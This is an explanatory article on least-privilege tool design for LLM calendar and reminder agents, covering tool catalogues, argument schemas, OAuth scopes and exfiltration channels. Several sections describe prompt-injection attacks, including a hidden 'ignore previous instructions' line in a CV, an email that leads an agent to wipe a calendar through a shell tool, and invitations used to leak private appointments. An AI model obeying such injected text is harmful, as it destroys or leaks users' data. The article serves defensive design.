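# Least-Privilege Tools for Language Model Agents: Limiting What a Calendar and Reminder Assistant Can Do

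## How agents use tools, and what least privilege means

A language model only produces text, so a developer must connect it to tools before it can add an appointment to a calendar. A tool is a software function with a name, a description and a list of accepted arguments, which the model can request while it works on a task. An agent is a language model running in a loop. The model requests an action, a program called the harness decides whether to execute it and returns the result, and the model continues from there.

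A model can act on the world only through its tools, so the developer who chooses them also limits what the model can do. Under the principle of least privilege, a half-century-old rule in computer security, a program has only the access its job requires. Any access beyond that is over-privilege, which does no harm while all goes well but matters when the model makes a mistake, and matters more when someone else steers it through text it reads.

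Suppose a phone assistant has two tools. `create_event` adds an appointment to the user's calendar. It accepts a title, a start and an end, and fuller versions also accept a guest list, a location and notes. `create_reminder` adds an item to the user's reminders and accepts a short text and a time. These two tools make up the assistant's whole tool catalogue, the set of tools available to the model. The assistant has no tool for reading the calendar, deleting an entry, sending a message or opening a web page.

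### One request, step by step

Suppose that on Monday 7 December 2026 the user types "remind me to call the dentist tomorrow at 2". The harness sends the model that sentence together with descriptions of both tools. It also has to send the date, because the model has no clock and needs the date to work out which day "tomorrow" is. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, a tool definition consists mainly of a name, a description of when and how to use the tool, and a schema, which is a formal list of the arguments and their types. OpenAI's service inserts these definitions into the text the model reads. The model therefore receives a short description of each tool but not its code.

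The model can answer in prose, perhaps to ask whether the user meant two in the afternoon, or it can request a tool. Here it writes a structured call, something like `create_reminder(text: "Call the dentist", due: "2026-12-08 14:00")`. In the format that Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* sets out, a call contains an identifier, the tool's name and the input. The model's part ends when it has written this text, and the user's reminders have not yet changed. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that the model "never runs anything on its own".

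The harness now looks up the name among the functions it has and checks that the arguments include a text and a date that parses and lies in the future. OpenAI offers a strict mode that makes the model's calls conform to the schema. Without it, conformity is best-effort. Strict mode constrains only the form of a call, so a well-formed reminder for the wrong day still passes. The harness can also show the call to the user before running it. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, recommends that a person always be able to deny a call. If the call passes, the harness uses the phone's reminder software to store the entry.

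The harness then returns the result to the model as a short message with the call's identifier, for instance "reminder created, Tuesday 14:00". The model reads it and either requests another tool or writes a closing sentence to the user. If the model had left out the time, the harness could have returned an error message instead. Anthropic reports that its Claude models retry an invalid call two or three times before they apologise. The loop ends when the model stops requesting tools.

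The arrangement is most useful when the model goes wrong. For example, the model might write a call to `delete_event`, a tool the assistant does not have. OpenAI's sample code compares the name in each call with the application's functions and raises an error when none matches, so no event is deleted, whatever led the model to write the call. The agent's action space is the full set of calls, including their arguments, that the harness would execute. A developer can work it out by reading the harness, without any theory of how the model behaves.

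One exception is the set of tools that Anthropic runs on its own servers, including web search, web fetching and code execution. The developer enables these tools in the request, and the server usually executes a call before the developer's application sees it. The model still runs nothing itself, but the application can't check the call before it takes effect.

### Three principles from 1975

Saltzer and Schroeder gave the principle of least privilege its classic form in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). No one at the time had a complete method for building a large system without security flaws. They attributed this partly to the goal being a negative one, since a secure system must prevent every unauthorised action. They instead offered eight design principles drawn from experience, which Levchenko (2017) reprints from the original page in *Principles*, a set of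 lecture slides for a computer security course.

Under least privilege, every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The first reason for this is to limit the damage from accidents and errors, which can happen without an attack. The second is that fewer privileged programs interact with one another, so anyone who suspects a misuse has fewer programs to audit. Both reasons apply to the two-tool assistant. A misunderstanding leaves the user with a stray reminder, whereas an assistant with full control of the calendar might have cleared a week. If a strange entry turns up, there are two functions to inspect.

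A second principle, fail-safe defaults, is that a system should refuse any access that no rule allows. Saltzer and Schroeder, who credited E. Glaser with suggesting it in 1965, argued that a mistake in a list of allowed actions tends to block something legitimate, which users soon complain about, while a mistake in a list of forbidden actions tends to let something through, which may go unnoticed in normal use. A harness that executes only a defined set of tools follows this principle, but one that gives the model a general-purpose calendar interface and then tries to filter out dangerous calls does not.

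Complete mediation, the third principle, requires a check on every access to every object. Stored approvals are therefore suspect, since they can become outdated when someone's rights change. An agent's harness is a convenient place for these checks because it can check each call before executing it. Saltzer and Schroeder also require a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and agents meet this requirement poorly. The harness can identify the model as the source of a call, but it can't determine from the call alone whether the model was acting on the user's words or on something a stranger wrote.

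### Capabilities and the confused deputy

Systems traditionally use one of two methods to decide whether a program may use an object. The first is an access control list, which belongs to the object and records who may use it. When a program asks for the object by name, the system identifies who is asking and checks the list. The second is a capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder called "an unforgeable ticket" because whoever presents it has the right to use the object it names.

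A single table can represent both access lists and capabilities, with programs down the side and objects along the top. An access list is a column, and the capabilities one program holds are a row. In *Robust Composition*, a doctoral thesis on combining programs that do not trust one another, Miller (2006) disputes that this is the only difference between the two. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that access control and capability systems are fundamentally different.

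How a program refers to things affects how much access it needs. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro compare two Unix commands that both copy a file. The command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` gives the copying program two names. Since the user could have typed any names, the program needs permission to read and write every file the user can. With `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell (the program that interprets the user's typing) opens the two files itself and passes on two open connections, which are all the access `cat` needs. Like these connections, a capability both identifies an object and grants the right to use it. A `create_event` tool that accepts a calendar's name needs access to every calendar the user might mean, including those of colleagues, but one that the harness has already tied to the user's personal calendar needs access only to that calendar.

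*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) shows what can go wrong when a program gets a file's name from one party and permission to write to it from another. The story, which Hardy calls "nearly true", takes place at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates users' code, kept usage statistics in a file in a system directory, so the company gave the compiler permission to write in that directory. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had permission to write there, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

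Every component had followed its rules. The compiler was a deputy acting for both the company and the user, and it had no way to indicate whose authority it was using for a particular write. Hardy considered the obvious patches and found problems with each. A ban on writing to the system directory would block people with a legitimate reason to write there, and a ban on that one file name would leave other sensitive files exposed. The rules for opening a file eventually needed fourteen boolean operators. Capabilities solve the problem. The compiler holds one for the statistics file, and the user supplies another for the output file. A user without access to the billing file has no capability for it and so cannot supply one.

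A calendar assistant is also a deputy. It acts with the user's right to change the calendar, and it may read text that other people wrote. If a stranger's text leads it to add an entry, the stranger has used a right that only the user had.

### Permission and authority

Miller distinguishes two meanings of "access". Permission is what a program may do directly, and authority is what it can bring about, directly or through others. In his example, Alice may write to `/etc/passwd`, the Unix file that lists a computer's accounts. Bob may not, but he may talk to Alice, who writes whatever he asks. Bob therefore has authority over the file even though he has no permission over it. His authority depends on both the permissions in the system and how Alice behaves.

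It follows that a review of permissions alone can pass a dangerous arrangement. The thing to know is a program's eventual authority, everything it could ever cause, and nobody can compute that exactly, since it depends on the behaviour of every program along the way. Miller's answer is to compute a larger set that is sure to contain it:

$$\mathrm{EA} \subseteq \mathrm{BA} \subseteq \mathrm{TA}$$

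Here EA is eventual authority. TA is a bound based only on the arrangement of permissions, assuming that every program is hostile. BA is a tighter bound that accounts for what some programs actually do. If an effect lies outside either bound, it lies outside EA, and the designer can rule it out. TA is easy to compute, but relying on it would rule out many harmless designs, so Miller prefers BA.

An agent fits this scheme fairly well. Nobody can guarantee how the model will behave, so a careful designer treats it as hostile and assumes it will make any call available to it. The harness is ordinary code that people can read and test, so the designer can rely on it to block calls. The agent's possible effects are then the calls in its action space and everything that follows from them.

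If `create_event` accepts guests, the model has permission to add an entry to the user's own calendar. But calendar services send invitations to guests, so the model also has the authority to send text to any address. Miller found it unclear whether Saltzer and Schroeder's principle means least permission or least authority, and called the difference "enormous". For a calendar assistant, the guest list is a problem only under the second reading. The definitions of permission and authority were informal until *Permission and Authority Revisited* (2016), by Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, including Miller, proposed formal ones for a small programming language.

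### Prompt injection, and why calendars are exposed to it

Hardy's compiler could have kept its two masters apart with the right mechanism, but a language model may not be able to. Prompt injection is text in material the model reads that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application. The candidate can do this without access to the recruiter's system. Security specialists call this indirect prompt injection.

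The comparison in the title is with an older attack on databases, in which an attacker types a command into a field meant for data. Programmers can prevent that attack completely by making the database engine keep commands and data separate. A model has no such separation. It receives the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's CV as one run of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can train a model to give priority to instructions, mark untrusted passages or try to detect attacks, all of which make an attack less likely to succeed. David C thinks the attack may never be fully preventable and describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". David C advises developers to concentrate on ordinary code that limits what the system can do, and to judge the worst case as though the attacker controlled the tools directly. This is close to Miller's practice of assuming that a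 program is hostile, but applied only to the model.

Calendars give an attacker an unusually easy way in, because anyone who knows a person's address can send an invitation and write its title and description. Google's *Manage invitations in Calendar* lists three settings for when an invitation goes onto the calendar. Under "From everyone", every invitation is added before the user responds. Under the known-senders setting, which Google's *Prevent spam by adding invitations from known senders only to your calendar* (2022) introduced, only invitations from contacts, members of the same organisation and people the user has dealt with before are added this way, and the rest arrive by email. The strictest setting adds an invitation only after the user responds to it.

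Brown University moved its staff and students from the first setting to the second in 2026 because scammers were placing events with malicious links directly on people's calendars, often with no accompanying email for the university's filters to catch (Grossi, 2026, *Google Calendaring with Outside Collaborators*). It is hard to tell from outside which setting a person has. *How to Prevent Spam Events on Your Google Calendar* (Oliveira, 2025), also from Brown, lists "From everyone" as Google's default, while *How to allow Google Calendar invitations from unknown senders*, a help page that the scheduling company Calendly updated in September 2026, lists the default as known senders only. Organisations can also set their own default, which users can override, according to Google's *Automatically add events to calendars*.

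Scammers wrote those events for people to read, but an assistant that reads out the day's appointments receives the same text, mixed in with the user's own entries and in the same format. Researchers have hijacked real calendar assistants this way. The known-senders setting reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it, because anyone the user has dealt with before counts as known, and an unknown sender's invitation still arrives in the inbox, which many assistants also read.

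### Where a developer can restrict the assistant

The two-tool assistant has no tool for reading the calendar, so a stranger's invitation has no direct way to reach its model. That protection comes from the tool catalogue, the choice of which tools exist. A developer can restrict the same assistant at three more layers. One is the arguments: `create_event` can leave out the guest list, or accept only dates within the coming year. Another, below the tools, is the permissions that the phone and the calendar service grant to the harness, for example through OAuth scopes, which are named bundles of access that a user approves for an app. These limits hold even if the harness has a bug.

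The remaining layer is selecting tools for each task. While handling the dentist request, the harness could offer `create_reminder` and withhold `create_event`. OpenAI's interface has a setting that limits a single request to some of the tools in the list. David C relays a rule for this layer from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. While a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. Under this rule, the assistant could not create reminders while reading a stranger's invitation, because the stranger has no right to put reminders on the user's phone.

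## The tool catalogue: what a model can do with only two tools

A tool that does not exist needs no further restriction, so a developer who wants to limit an assistant can start with the catalogue. The action space, every call that the harness would execute, has a simple formal definition. Let $T$ be the set of tool names that the harness accepts and, for each tool $t$ in that set, let $A_t$ be the set of arguments it accepts for $t$. The action space is then

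$$S = \{(t, a) : t \in T,\ a \in A_t\}$$

For the phone assistant, $T$ contains only `create_event` and `create_reminder`. $S$ includes the pair of `create_reminder` and the arguments "Call the dentist, 8 December 2026, 14:00". It excludes the same reminder dated 2019, provided the harness refuses past dates, and any pair that begins with `delete_event`. A developer can shrink $S$ by removing a name from $T$ or by accepting fewer arguments for a name that stays.

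The number of possible calls is a poor guide to danger. If `create_reminder` accepts any text of up to 100 keyboard characters and any minute of the coming year, it allows roughly $3 \times 10^{203}$ different calls, but all of them only add an item to the user's reminders. A `clear_calendar` tool that took no arguments would add just one possible call, which would delete every appointment.

The possible effects of the calls are a better guide. Let $R(S)$ be the set of situations that some sequence of calls from $S$ could produce, where a situation covers the user's calendar and reminders and whatever other people have received or learned. As with Miller's bounds on authority, the designer assumes the worst, that the model may make any of the calls in any order. For the two-tool assistant, every situation in $R(S)$ is the present one plus some number of new entries. As long as `create_event`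 always makes a new entry, no sequence of calls can remove or change an existing appointment. No call returns calendar text to the model. If `create_event` accepts guests, $R(S)$ also includes situations in which other people have received invitations, a danger that comes from the arguments of a permitted call.

### One method out of 38

Google's Calendar API, the interface through which other programs work with Google Calendar, shows how much the two-tool catalogue leaves out. The interface consists of methods, each a separate operation that a program can request. Google listed 37 of them in April 2026. In June it added another, which Google's *Calendars* describes as a way for administrators to transfer a secondary calendar from one user to another within an organisation. The 38 methods in Google's current reference fall into these groups:

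| Kind of access | What the methods do | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Fetch events, calendars, free/busy times, user settings and sharing rules, or watch them for changes | 17 |
| Adding events | Insert an event, import a copy of one, or create one from a line of text | 3 |
| Editing events | Change an event or move it to another calendar | 3 |
| Deleting | Delete one event, all events on the primary calendar, or a whole secondary calendar | 3 |
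| Sharing and ownership | Add, change or remove access rules, or transfer a calendar | 5 |
| Changing calendars | Create a calendar, change its details, or alter the user's list of calendars | 7 |

The assistant needs one of these. Its `create_event` tool can use any of the three methods that add events. `create_reminder` uses none of them, because the interface has no method for items on a reminders list.

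Some of the 37 removed methods could do more damage than others. The one that clears the primary calendar deletes all its events in a single request. The sharing methods could do harm that is harder to notice, since an access rule that lets an outsider read the calendar would stay in force after the conversation ended. The interface only lets programs read the user's general settings, but Google announced in November 2026 that programs could also update a user's working hours, as a property of the primary calendar. A program with the older methods for changing calendars can therefore now use them to change working hours.

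### Why a missing tool is stronger than a rule

A developer could instead give the model all 38 methods and a written rule never to delete or share anything. The rule would probably work most of the time, but a prompt injection can override it because it is only more text for the model to read.

Suppose the model breaks the rule once in every thousand attempts to trick it. An attacker who makes a thousand independent attempts succeeds at least once with probability $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, about 63%. A real attacker can do better by reusing wording that works. If the catalogue has no deleting tool, the probability is zero for any number of attempts, because the harness rejects the call each time.

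*LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, part of a list of security risks from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), advises developers to enforce authorisation in the systems that carry out the actions and not to leave it to the model. Google's guidance for Android developers, *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, likewise warns against relying on the model to decide whether an action is allowed.

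The same limit applies when nobody is attacking. *Testing Claude's Native Integration with Reminders and Calendar on iOS and iPadOS* describes a test of Claude, Anthropic's assistant, on an iPad by the Apple news site MacStories in late summer 2025. The reviewer asked for a series of reminders in a list named "Work". No such list existed, so Claude put them in the default list. When the reviewer asked to have them moved, Claude went through its four reminder tools, which could search lists and create, update or delete reminders, and concluded that it could not make a new list. It decided to tell the reviewer to create one by hand. The restriction caused a minor inconvenience here, but a single test with a cooperative model is no evidence about attacks. The restriction remained in June 2026, when Anthropic's *Use Claude with iOS apps* still ruled out creating or editing the lists themselves.

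The guarantee depends on the harness rejecting every name outside $T$, and a developer can lose it without noticing. To save a few lines of code, a developer might send the model descriptions of two tools but have the harness look up each requested name among all the functions in a calendar library. Every function in the library is then in the action space, because the harness would run any of them. The model has no description of the function that clears a calendar, but Google's documentation is public, and an attacker could supply the name. Checking each name against a short explicit list, and returning an error for everything else, avoids this.

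Forgotten tools are a related problem. OWASP describes a developer who tries out an extension (its word for a tool or a bundle of tools) and replaces it with a better one, while the original stays available to the agent. In another OWASP example, a developer wants the agent to read documents and picks a ready-made extension that can also modify and delete them.

### How one general tool undoes the restriction

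The second condition is that no tool in the catalogue is general enough to do what the omitted tools would do. Suppose users keep asking the two-tool assistant questions such as "how many days until 3 April?", so the developer adds `run_command`, which can do the date arithmetic because it runs any command in the computer's shell. The harness also keeps, on the same machine, the access token it uses to add events to Google Calendar, and the token has broad permissions because nobody restricted them.

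The user now pastes in an email and asks for an event based on it. The email contains a hidden instruction to tidy up the calendar first. The model follows it and requests `run_command` with a command that reads the token from its file and sends Google a request to clear the primary calendar. The harness runs the command because the tool name is on its list and the argument is text, as the schema requires. The command deletes every appointment, although the catalogue has no tool for deleting anything.

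$A_t$ for `run_command` is the set of all command strings, including strings that do what each of the 38 methods does. $R(S)$ therefore grows to cover whatever the harness's account on that computer can do, and removing `create_event` from the catalogue would make no difference. The catalogue no longer limits the model, but the developer could restore a limit by running the commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment without network access or stored passwords. Adding `days_between`, a tool that accepts two dates and returns a number, would be simpler.

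Other general tools also widen the action space. A tool that fetches any web address exposes a model to strangers' text that it would not otherwise see. It can also leak private information, since the model can write that information into the address it requests. A browser logged in to the user's Google account lets the model press the delete button on the calendar's web page. Code execution is roughly as dangerous as a shell, depending on what the code can reach. Even a tool limited to one service can be too general, as `call_calendar_api(method, body)` would be, because it gives the model all 38 methods.

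This problem also affects people who restrict a calendar tool but not the agent's other tools. Classmethod's *I tried retrieving schedule items with Google Calendar connector in Claude Code* (2026) describes a March 2026 test of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, which can run shell commands. The user connected a Google calendar, blocked the tools that could write to it and asked for the next day's schedule, which Claude returned correctly. The article warns that an outsider's invitation could contain instructions, and that Claude might try to carry them out in the Bash shell. It reports no such attack, but the warning is sound because blocking the calendar's write tools doesn't limit what the shell can do.

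### What OWASP and Google advise

OWASP attributes excessive agency, its term for the weakness that lets a misled model do damage, to three root causes: too much functionality, too many permissions and too much autonomy. The tool catalogue mainly concerns functionality. OWASP advises giving the agent as few extensions as possible, with as few functions as possible in each, and avoiding open-ended extensions. In its example, an application has to write output to a file. Giving the model a shell command for this would also let it run any other command, so a tool that only writes files is safer.

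Google similarly advises Android developers to give the model only the tools it "absolutely needs to do its job", and to prefer a tool that reads one type of user setting over one that can execute any shell command.

OWASP also shows how the three causes combine, using the example of an assistant that summarises a person's email. The developer has chosen an extension that can send messages as well as read them, and a malicious email tricks the model into searching the inbox for sensitive information and forwarding it to the attacker. The attack would fail if the extension could only read mail, if the mail service granted read-only permission, or if the user had to press "send" on each message.

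Neither organisation presents an experiment that measures how much a smaller catalogue helps, so this is expert advice, not a test result. Concern has grown, though. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that excessive agency rose from sixth to third place in OWASP's August 2026 list. That ranking relies heavily on practitioners' opinions. OWASP says that prompt injection, which ranks first, would not make the top ten based on recorded incidents alone. It attributes this to teams working hard to stop such attacks, so that few successful ones reach public databases. Its advice on prompt injection is much the same as David C's.

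Making each tool single-purpose can make the catalogue longer. For example, a developer could split `manage_event`, which creates, changes or deletes events depending on one of its arguments, into three separate tools. The split alone doesn't change the size of the action space, but it lets the developer leave out the deleting tool and keep the other two.

### Four calendar catalogues compared

Calendar assistants differ mainly in whether they can read and whether they can write. The table compares four catalogues, assuming that none includes a general tool.

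| Catalogue | What the model can do | Harm from the model's own mistakes | Harm from a stranger's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create-only | Add events and reminders | Wrong or duplicate entries, which the model cannot find or remove | Reaches the model only if the user pastes it in; could then add false entries |
| Read-only | See titles, times, guests and notes | Wrong answers about the schedule | Arrives with any invitation; could distort an answer or put a malicious link in it |
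| Free/busy only | See when a person is occupied | A meeting proposed at a bad time | Titles and notes never reach the model; a false invitation might still block out time |
| Full read and write | See, add, change and delete events, and answer invitations | Lost or altered appointments, and mistaken notices to guests | All of the above, plus deleted events and private details sent to outsiders |

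The create-only and read-only catalogues protect the user in opposite ways. A create-only assistant can write but knows only what the user has told it. A read-only assistant may know about Thursday's hospital appointment but has no tool for passing that on, so a leak would have to go through its answer, for instance in a link that the user then opens. If a developer merges the two catalogues, both protections disappear. For two action spaces $S_1$ and $S_2$,

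$$R(S_1 \cup S_2) \supseteq R(S_1) \cup R(S_2)$$

and the left side can contain situations that neither catalogue allows on its own. With both sets of tools, and a guest list on `create_event`, the model can copy the title of the hospital appointment into an invitation addressed to a stranger. The instruction to do so could itself arrive as an invitation.

Leaving out the most alarming tool may achieve little. An assistant without a tool for clearing the calendar can still empty it if it can list events and delete them one at a time. This takes longer, which might give the user time to notice.

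The free/busy catalogue removes most of the private information and almost all of the text that could carry an attack, and it is still enough to find a meeting time. Google's calendar tools for agents, released as a preview in April 2026, include something close to it, a tool called `suggest_time`. According to Google's *MCP Reference*, the tool accepts people's email addresses and a range of dates and proposes times when they are available. A developer who offered only that tool would have roughly a free/busy assistant. Google's set also includes tools that return full event details, so an assistant given the whole set loses the protection.

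### How Claude's calendar tools grew

In August 2025, Claude for Android was close to the create-only type. According to Anthropic's *Using Claude with Android Apps*, it could draft messages, emails and calendar events, and it could set alarms and timers directly. To add an event, the user tapped a card in the conversation, which opened the calendar app with the details filled in, and then checked and saved the entry there. Claude needed no calendar permission, because Android lets one app pass a draft to another. It did not read existing events, messages or emails, so a stranger's invitation could not reach it through these tools.

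By June 2026, Anthropic's *Use Claude with Android apps* described a version of Claude that could read the calendar after asking permission, find free slots, and create, edit and delete events. It could also use the phone's location, show places on a map and, for some subscribers in the United States, read health data such as heart rate and sleep. It still could not read messages or emails, and the user still had to send any message it drafted. Each addition has an obvious use, but together they mean that one conversation could contain text written by an outsider, the user's medical readings and a draft message to someone else.

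The iPhone and iPad version could do more from the start. MacStories found in 2025 that it could already read the system calendar and search, create, change and delete reminders, with separate settings for read and write access. By June 2026, Anthropic described it as having access to calendar, reminders, location and health data, much the same combination as on Android, except that Android has no reminders tool.

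Claude's Google Calendar connector, a separate link to the user's Google account, was at first read-only but later gained write access. In December 2025, Anthropic's *Using the Gmail and Google Calendar Integrations* said Claude could not create or modify events or emails. By March 2026, Classmethod's tester had found write tools in the connector's settings and blocked them. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* said Claude could create, update and delete events, manage guest lists and answer invitations. Other Google Workspace connectors could send email and share files, by default only with the user's approval. Tom's Guide's *Claude can now send Gmail emails* suggested testing the new email feature before relying on it.

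On 2 December 2026, Anthropic's setup guide still described the connector as read-only, unable to change events or send invitations. Two days later, *Google Calendar*, the connector's entry in Anthropic's directory, listed nine tools, including `create_event`, `update_event` and `delete_event`. The setup guide is probably out of date, since the directory agrees with the October help page and the March test. Someone who relied on the guide would believe that a manipulated Claude could at worst give a wrong answer, when it could also delete appointments. The list of tools in the connector's settings is a better source on what Claude can do with a calendar than a description of the product.

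### Growth at Google and OpenAI

Google's assistant, Gemini, gained new abilities without a new tool name. Its calendar tool had been limited to the user's primary calendar since launch, but 9to5Google (2026) reported in January that it could now find, create, change and delete events on secondary and shared calendars. In the formal definition, $T$ can stay the same while $A_t$ grows. A mistaken deletion could now affect a calendar shared by the whole family.

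In March 2026, Google's *Create & manage your calendar events with Gemini Apps* listed two things Gemini could not do: invite people to events, and add or change the location or description of an existing event. These limits make it harder, but not impossible, to send text to outsiders. Gemini can change an event's name or time, and Google warns that users cannot undo the email guests receive when an event changes, so a new title may reach outside guests already invited to a meeting.

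Users also ask for larger catalogues. In a post headed *Request* on OpenAI's community forum, a user who liked how ChatGPT read and summarised a Google calendar asked for it to be able to create, edit and delete events and accept invitations. The request is reasonable, since an assistant that can only describe a schedule leaves the scheduling to the user. By August 2026, OpenAI had also placed actions for Google Meet, Google's video-calling service, under Google Calendar in ChatGPT, including access to recordings and transcripts. A company that allows every action in the calendar app may therefore be letting the model read what people said in their meetings.

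### Judging a new tool against the whole set

In each of these cases the new tool looks harmless on its own, so it is more useful to compare $R(S)$ before and after the addition. Suppose the developer of the two-tool assistant wants to add `read_events` so that the assistant can warn about clashes. The new tool can't change the calendar, but it shows the model every private appointment, along with text from anyone who can send an invitation. The guest list on `create_event` was a minor risk while the model knew only what the user typed. Once the model can read the calendar, the guest list becomes a way to send those appointments to strangers. The developer could remove the guest list at the same time, or use a free/busy tool to find clashes instead.

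Administrators face the same decision whenever a supplier adds tools to a product they already use. OpenAI lets them choose in advance whether to enable all new actions in ChatGPT's Outlook calendar app, only those that read, or none. Disabling them all follows the principle of fail-safe defaults. Connectors from other companies need the same caution, and Anthropic warns in its directory that it cannot verify that their tools "won't change".

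The middle option, enabling only new actions that read, is safe for an assistant that can only read. But if the assistant can already send invitations, a new tool for reading meeting transcripts may be the most dangerous addition, because it gives the assistant private information that the invitations could leak.

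## The arguments: closing channels inside a permitted call

Depending on its arguments, a call that creates a calendar event can also email a stranger, show the user a misleading link or fill every day of the calendar. Some arguments open an exfiltration channel, which is any permitted action that can carry private data out because an outsider can see its effect. Others let an attacker mislead the user or clutter the calendar without leaking anything.

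Google's *Events* reference page lists only a start and an end as required for inserting an event. The title and more than fifty other properties are optional. Google's *MCP Tools Reference* describes `create_event`, a calendar tool for agents that accepts 23 arguments and requires only a title, a start and an end.

### What one call to create an event can do

The guest list is the most dangerous field because it accepts anyone's address. According to Google's *Create events*, the new event appears on each guest's primary calendar under the same event ID.

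A separate setting controls whether Google also emails the guests. If a model omits it, the insert method sends no notifications, although Google notes that some emails may go out anyway. The tool for models notifies every guest by default.

The guest options can also cause harm. Guests can see one another's addresses and invite more people unless the caller turns these options off. The caller can also let guests modify the event, though this is off by default. An outsider with that permission could rewrite the event after the user had checked it. The caller can set a guest's response too, so a new event could show a colleague as having accepted when they have not answered.

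The description can contain HTML, so a link's text can differ from its URL. A link labeled "Join the call" might lead to a page that asks for the user's password. The location is free text, and Google uses an address there to show a map and tell the user when to leave, so a false address could send them to the wrong place. Either field could also hold a prompt injection for an assistant that later reads the calendar.

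An event without guests can still reach other people, because many users share a calendar with their family or team. The `calendarId` argument determines which calendar receives the event. Setting the visibility argument to "public" shows the event's details to everyone who can read that calendar, while "private" shows them only to guests. Researchers have already led a real assistant to copy a user's private meetings into a new event, and a shared calendar would expose such a copy even if the event had no guests.

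Recurrence rules use a standard text format. The rule `RRULE:FREQ=DAILY`, with no end date, repeats the event every day indefinitely. Even without an attacker, a model could write that rule after misreading "every day this week".

An attachment consists of a link to a file and, in the tool for models, a title. The file's sharing settings determine whether a guest can open it, but a title such as "Severance terms, draft 3" may reveal sensitive information even to a guest who can't. The tool for models also accepts the address of a specific Google Meet call, so an event could lead the user into a stranger's meeting. The insert method is more restrictive because it ignores video-call data unless the calling program sets a version number.

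Some event fields are easy to overlook because people rarely see them, and a reviewer who checked only titles and notes would miss them. A program that uses the insert method can choose the event's ID, a string of up to 1,024 characters that guests' copies share, and can attach extra properties to those copies. A working-location event can record the user's building, floor and desk.

### What a reminder can do

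A reminder has fewer channels than a calendar event. In Google's *REST Resource*, the reference page for items in Google Tasks, a task has no guest field. Its title can have up to 1,024 characters and its notes up to 8,192. Google discards the time of day from the due date, so "call the dentist tomorrow at 2" would lose the time if set through this interface. A task can also have links, but the documentation in the source code of Chromium, Google's open-source browser project, marks them as read-only. A caller can therefore add a web address only by writing it in the title or the notes.

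The remaining risks mostly concern the user. False text in a reminder can mislead someone, and instructions planted there can reach an assistant that later reads it. A caller can also mark a task completed, which could hide a reminder the user was counting on. If the user's reminder app allows shared lists, the choice of list matters too, because other people could see the reminder.

### A broad schema and a narrow one

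The broad schema below follows Google's tool for models but omits minor fields. The narrow version would suit the two-tool assistant.

| Argument | Broad `create_event` | Narrow `create_event` |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Any text | 1 to 80 characters, without links or email addresses |
| Start | Any date and time | On a quarter-hour within the next 365 days |
| End | Any date and time | Replaced by a length of 15, 30, 45, 60, 90 or 120 minutes |
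| Recurrence | Any list of recurrence rules | None, or weekly or monthly for 2 to 12 occurrences |
| Guests | Any number of addresses, with options for each | No such argument |
| Notifications | None, outside guests only, or all guests | No such argument; the harness sets "none" |
| Description and location | Any text; HTML in the description | No such arguments |
| Calendar | Any calendar the user can write to | No such argument; the harness uses the personal calendar |
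| Visibility | Default, public or private | No such argument; the harness sets "private" |
| Attachments and video call | Any file link or Meet address | No such arguments |

The harness also limits the assistant to ten new events a day.

Without a guest field, the model cannot enter an address for Google to send an invitation to. The user can still add guests by hand. *Hardened Google Workspace MCP*, a modified set of open-source Google tools for Claude Code, omits the field because Google sends invitations automatically. According to its documentation, the changes reduce the risk of leaks but do not eliminate it. For example, Claude could write private information into a document that an attacker has shared with the user. Existing events probably pose a similar risk, since the calendar tool can still update an event that already has outside guests. The project does not include this case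 in its list of remaining risks. A create-only assistant avoids it because it has no tool for changing events.

The harness fills in the calendar, visibility and notification setting, much as a Unix shell opens files for `cat`, so the model can't choose the wrong calendar. Google's approach to time zones is weaker. Its tool has a time-zone field with an instruction to use it only when the user has stated a time zone. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls this a "Pretty Please" description, which can guide a model but can't guarantee that it complies. Leaving the field out prevents the model from setting a time zone the user didn't state, but the model must then convert "3 p.m. Tokyo time" itself.

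The length limit and the lack of a description field leave little room for a persuasive message. The harness should reject a title that contains a link rather than delete the link. Deletion can join the surrounding text into a new link, and rejection gives the model a chance to correct the call. No pattern catches every link, because many apps make a bare `example.com` or a phone number tappable. A rule against any full stop between two letters would also block "St.Mary's", but it is better to block too much than too little, as with fail-safe defaults.

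With both the recurrence cap and the quota, the assistant can add at most 120 calendar entries in a day, whereas a single uncapped daily rule adds entries without end. The quota cannot be part of the schema, which describes one call at a time, so the harness must keep a count across conversations. The "within the next 365 days" limit also needs ordinary code, because it depends on today's date. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and identifies limiting the combined effect of many separately permitted calls as one of the main unresolved gaps, which a daily quota addresses only crudely.

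### How much data one call can carry

Suppose an outsider can see every argument of a call. The call can then tell the outsider which member of $A_t$, the set of accepted arguments, the model chose, and nothing else. The most it can carry, in bits, is

$$C_t = \log_2 |A_t|$$

and $n$ calls carry at most $n$ times as much. If the arguments are independent, the capacities of the fields add up.

| Field | Possible values | Capacity in bits |
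|---|---|---|
| Title of 80 characters, from 95 printable ones | $95^{80}$ | 526 |
| Title from a menu of 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Start on a 15-minute grid within one year | 35,040 | 15 |
| Length, from six choices | 6 | 2.6 |
| Recurrence in the narrow schema | 23 | 4.5 |
| Event ID of 1,024 characters, chosen by the caller | $32^{1024}$ | 5,120 |
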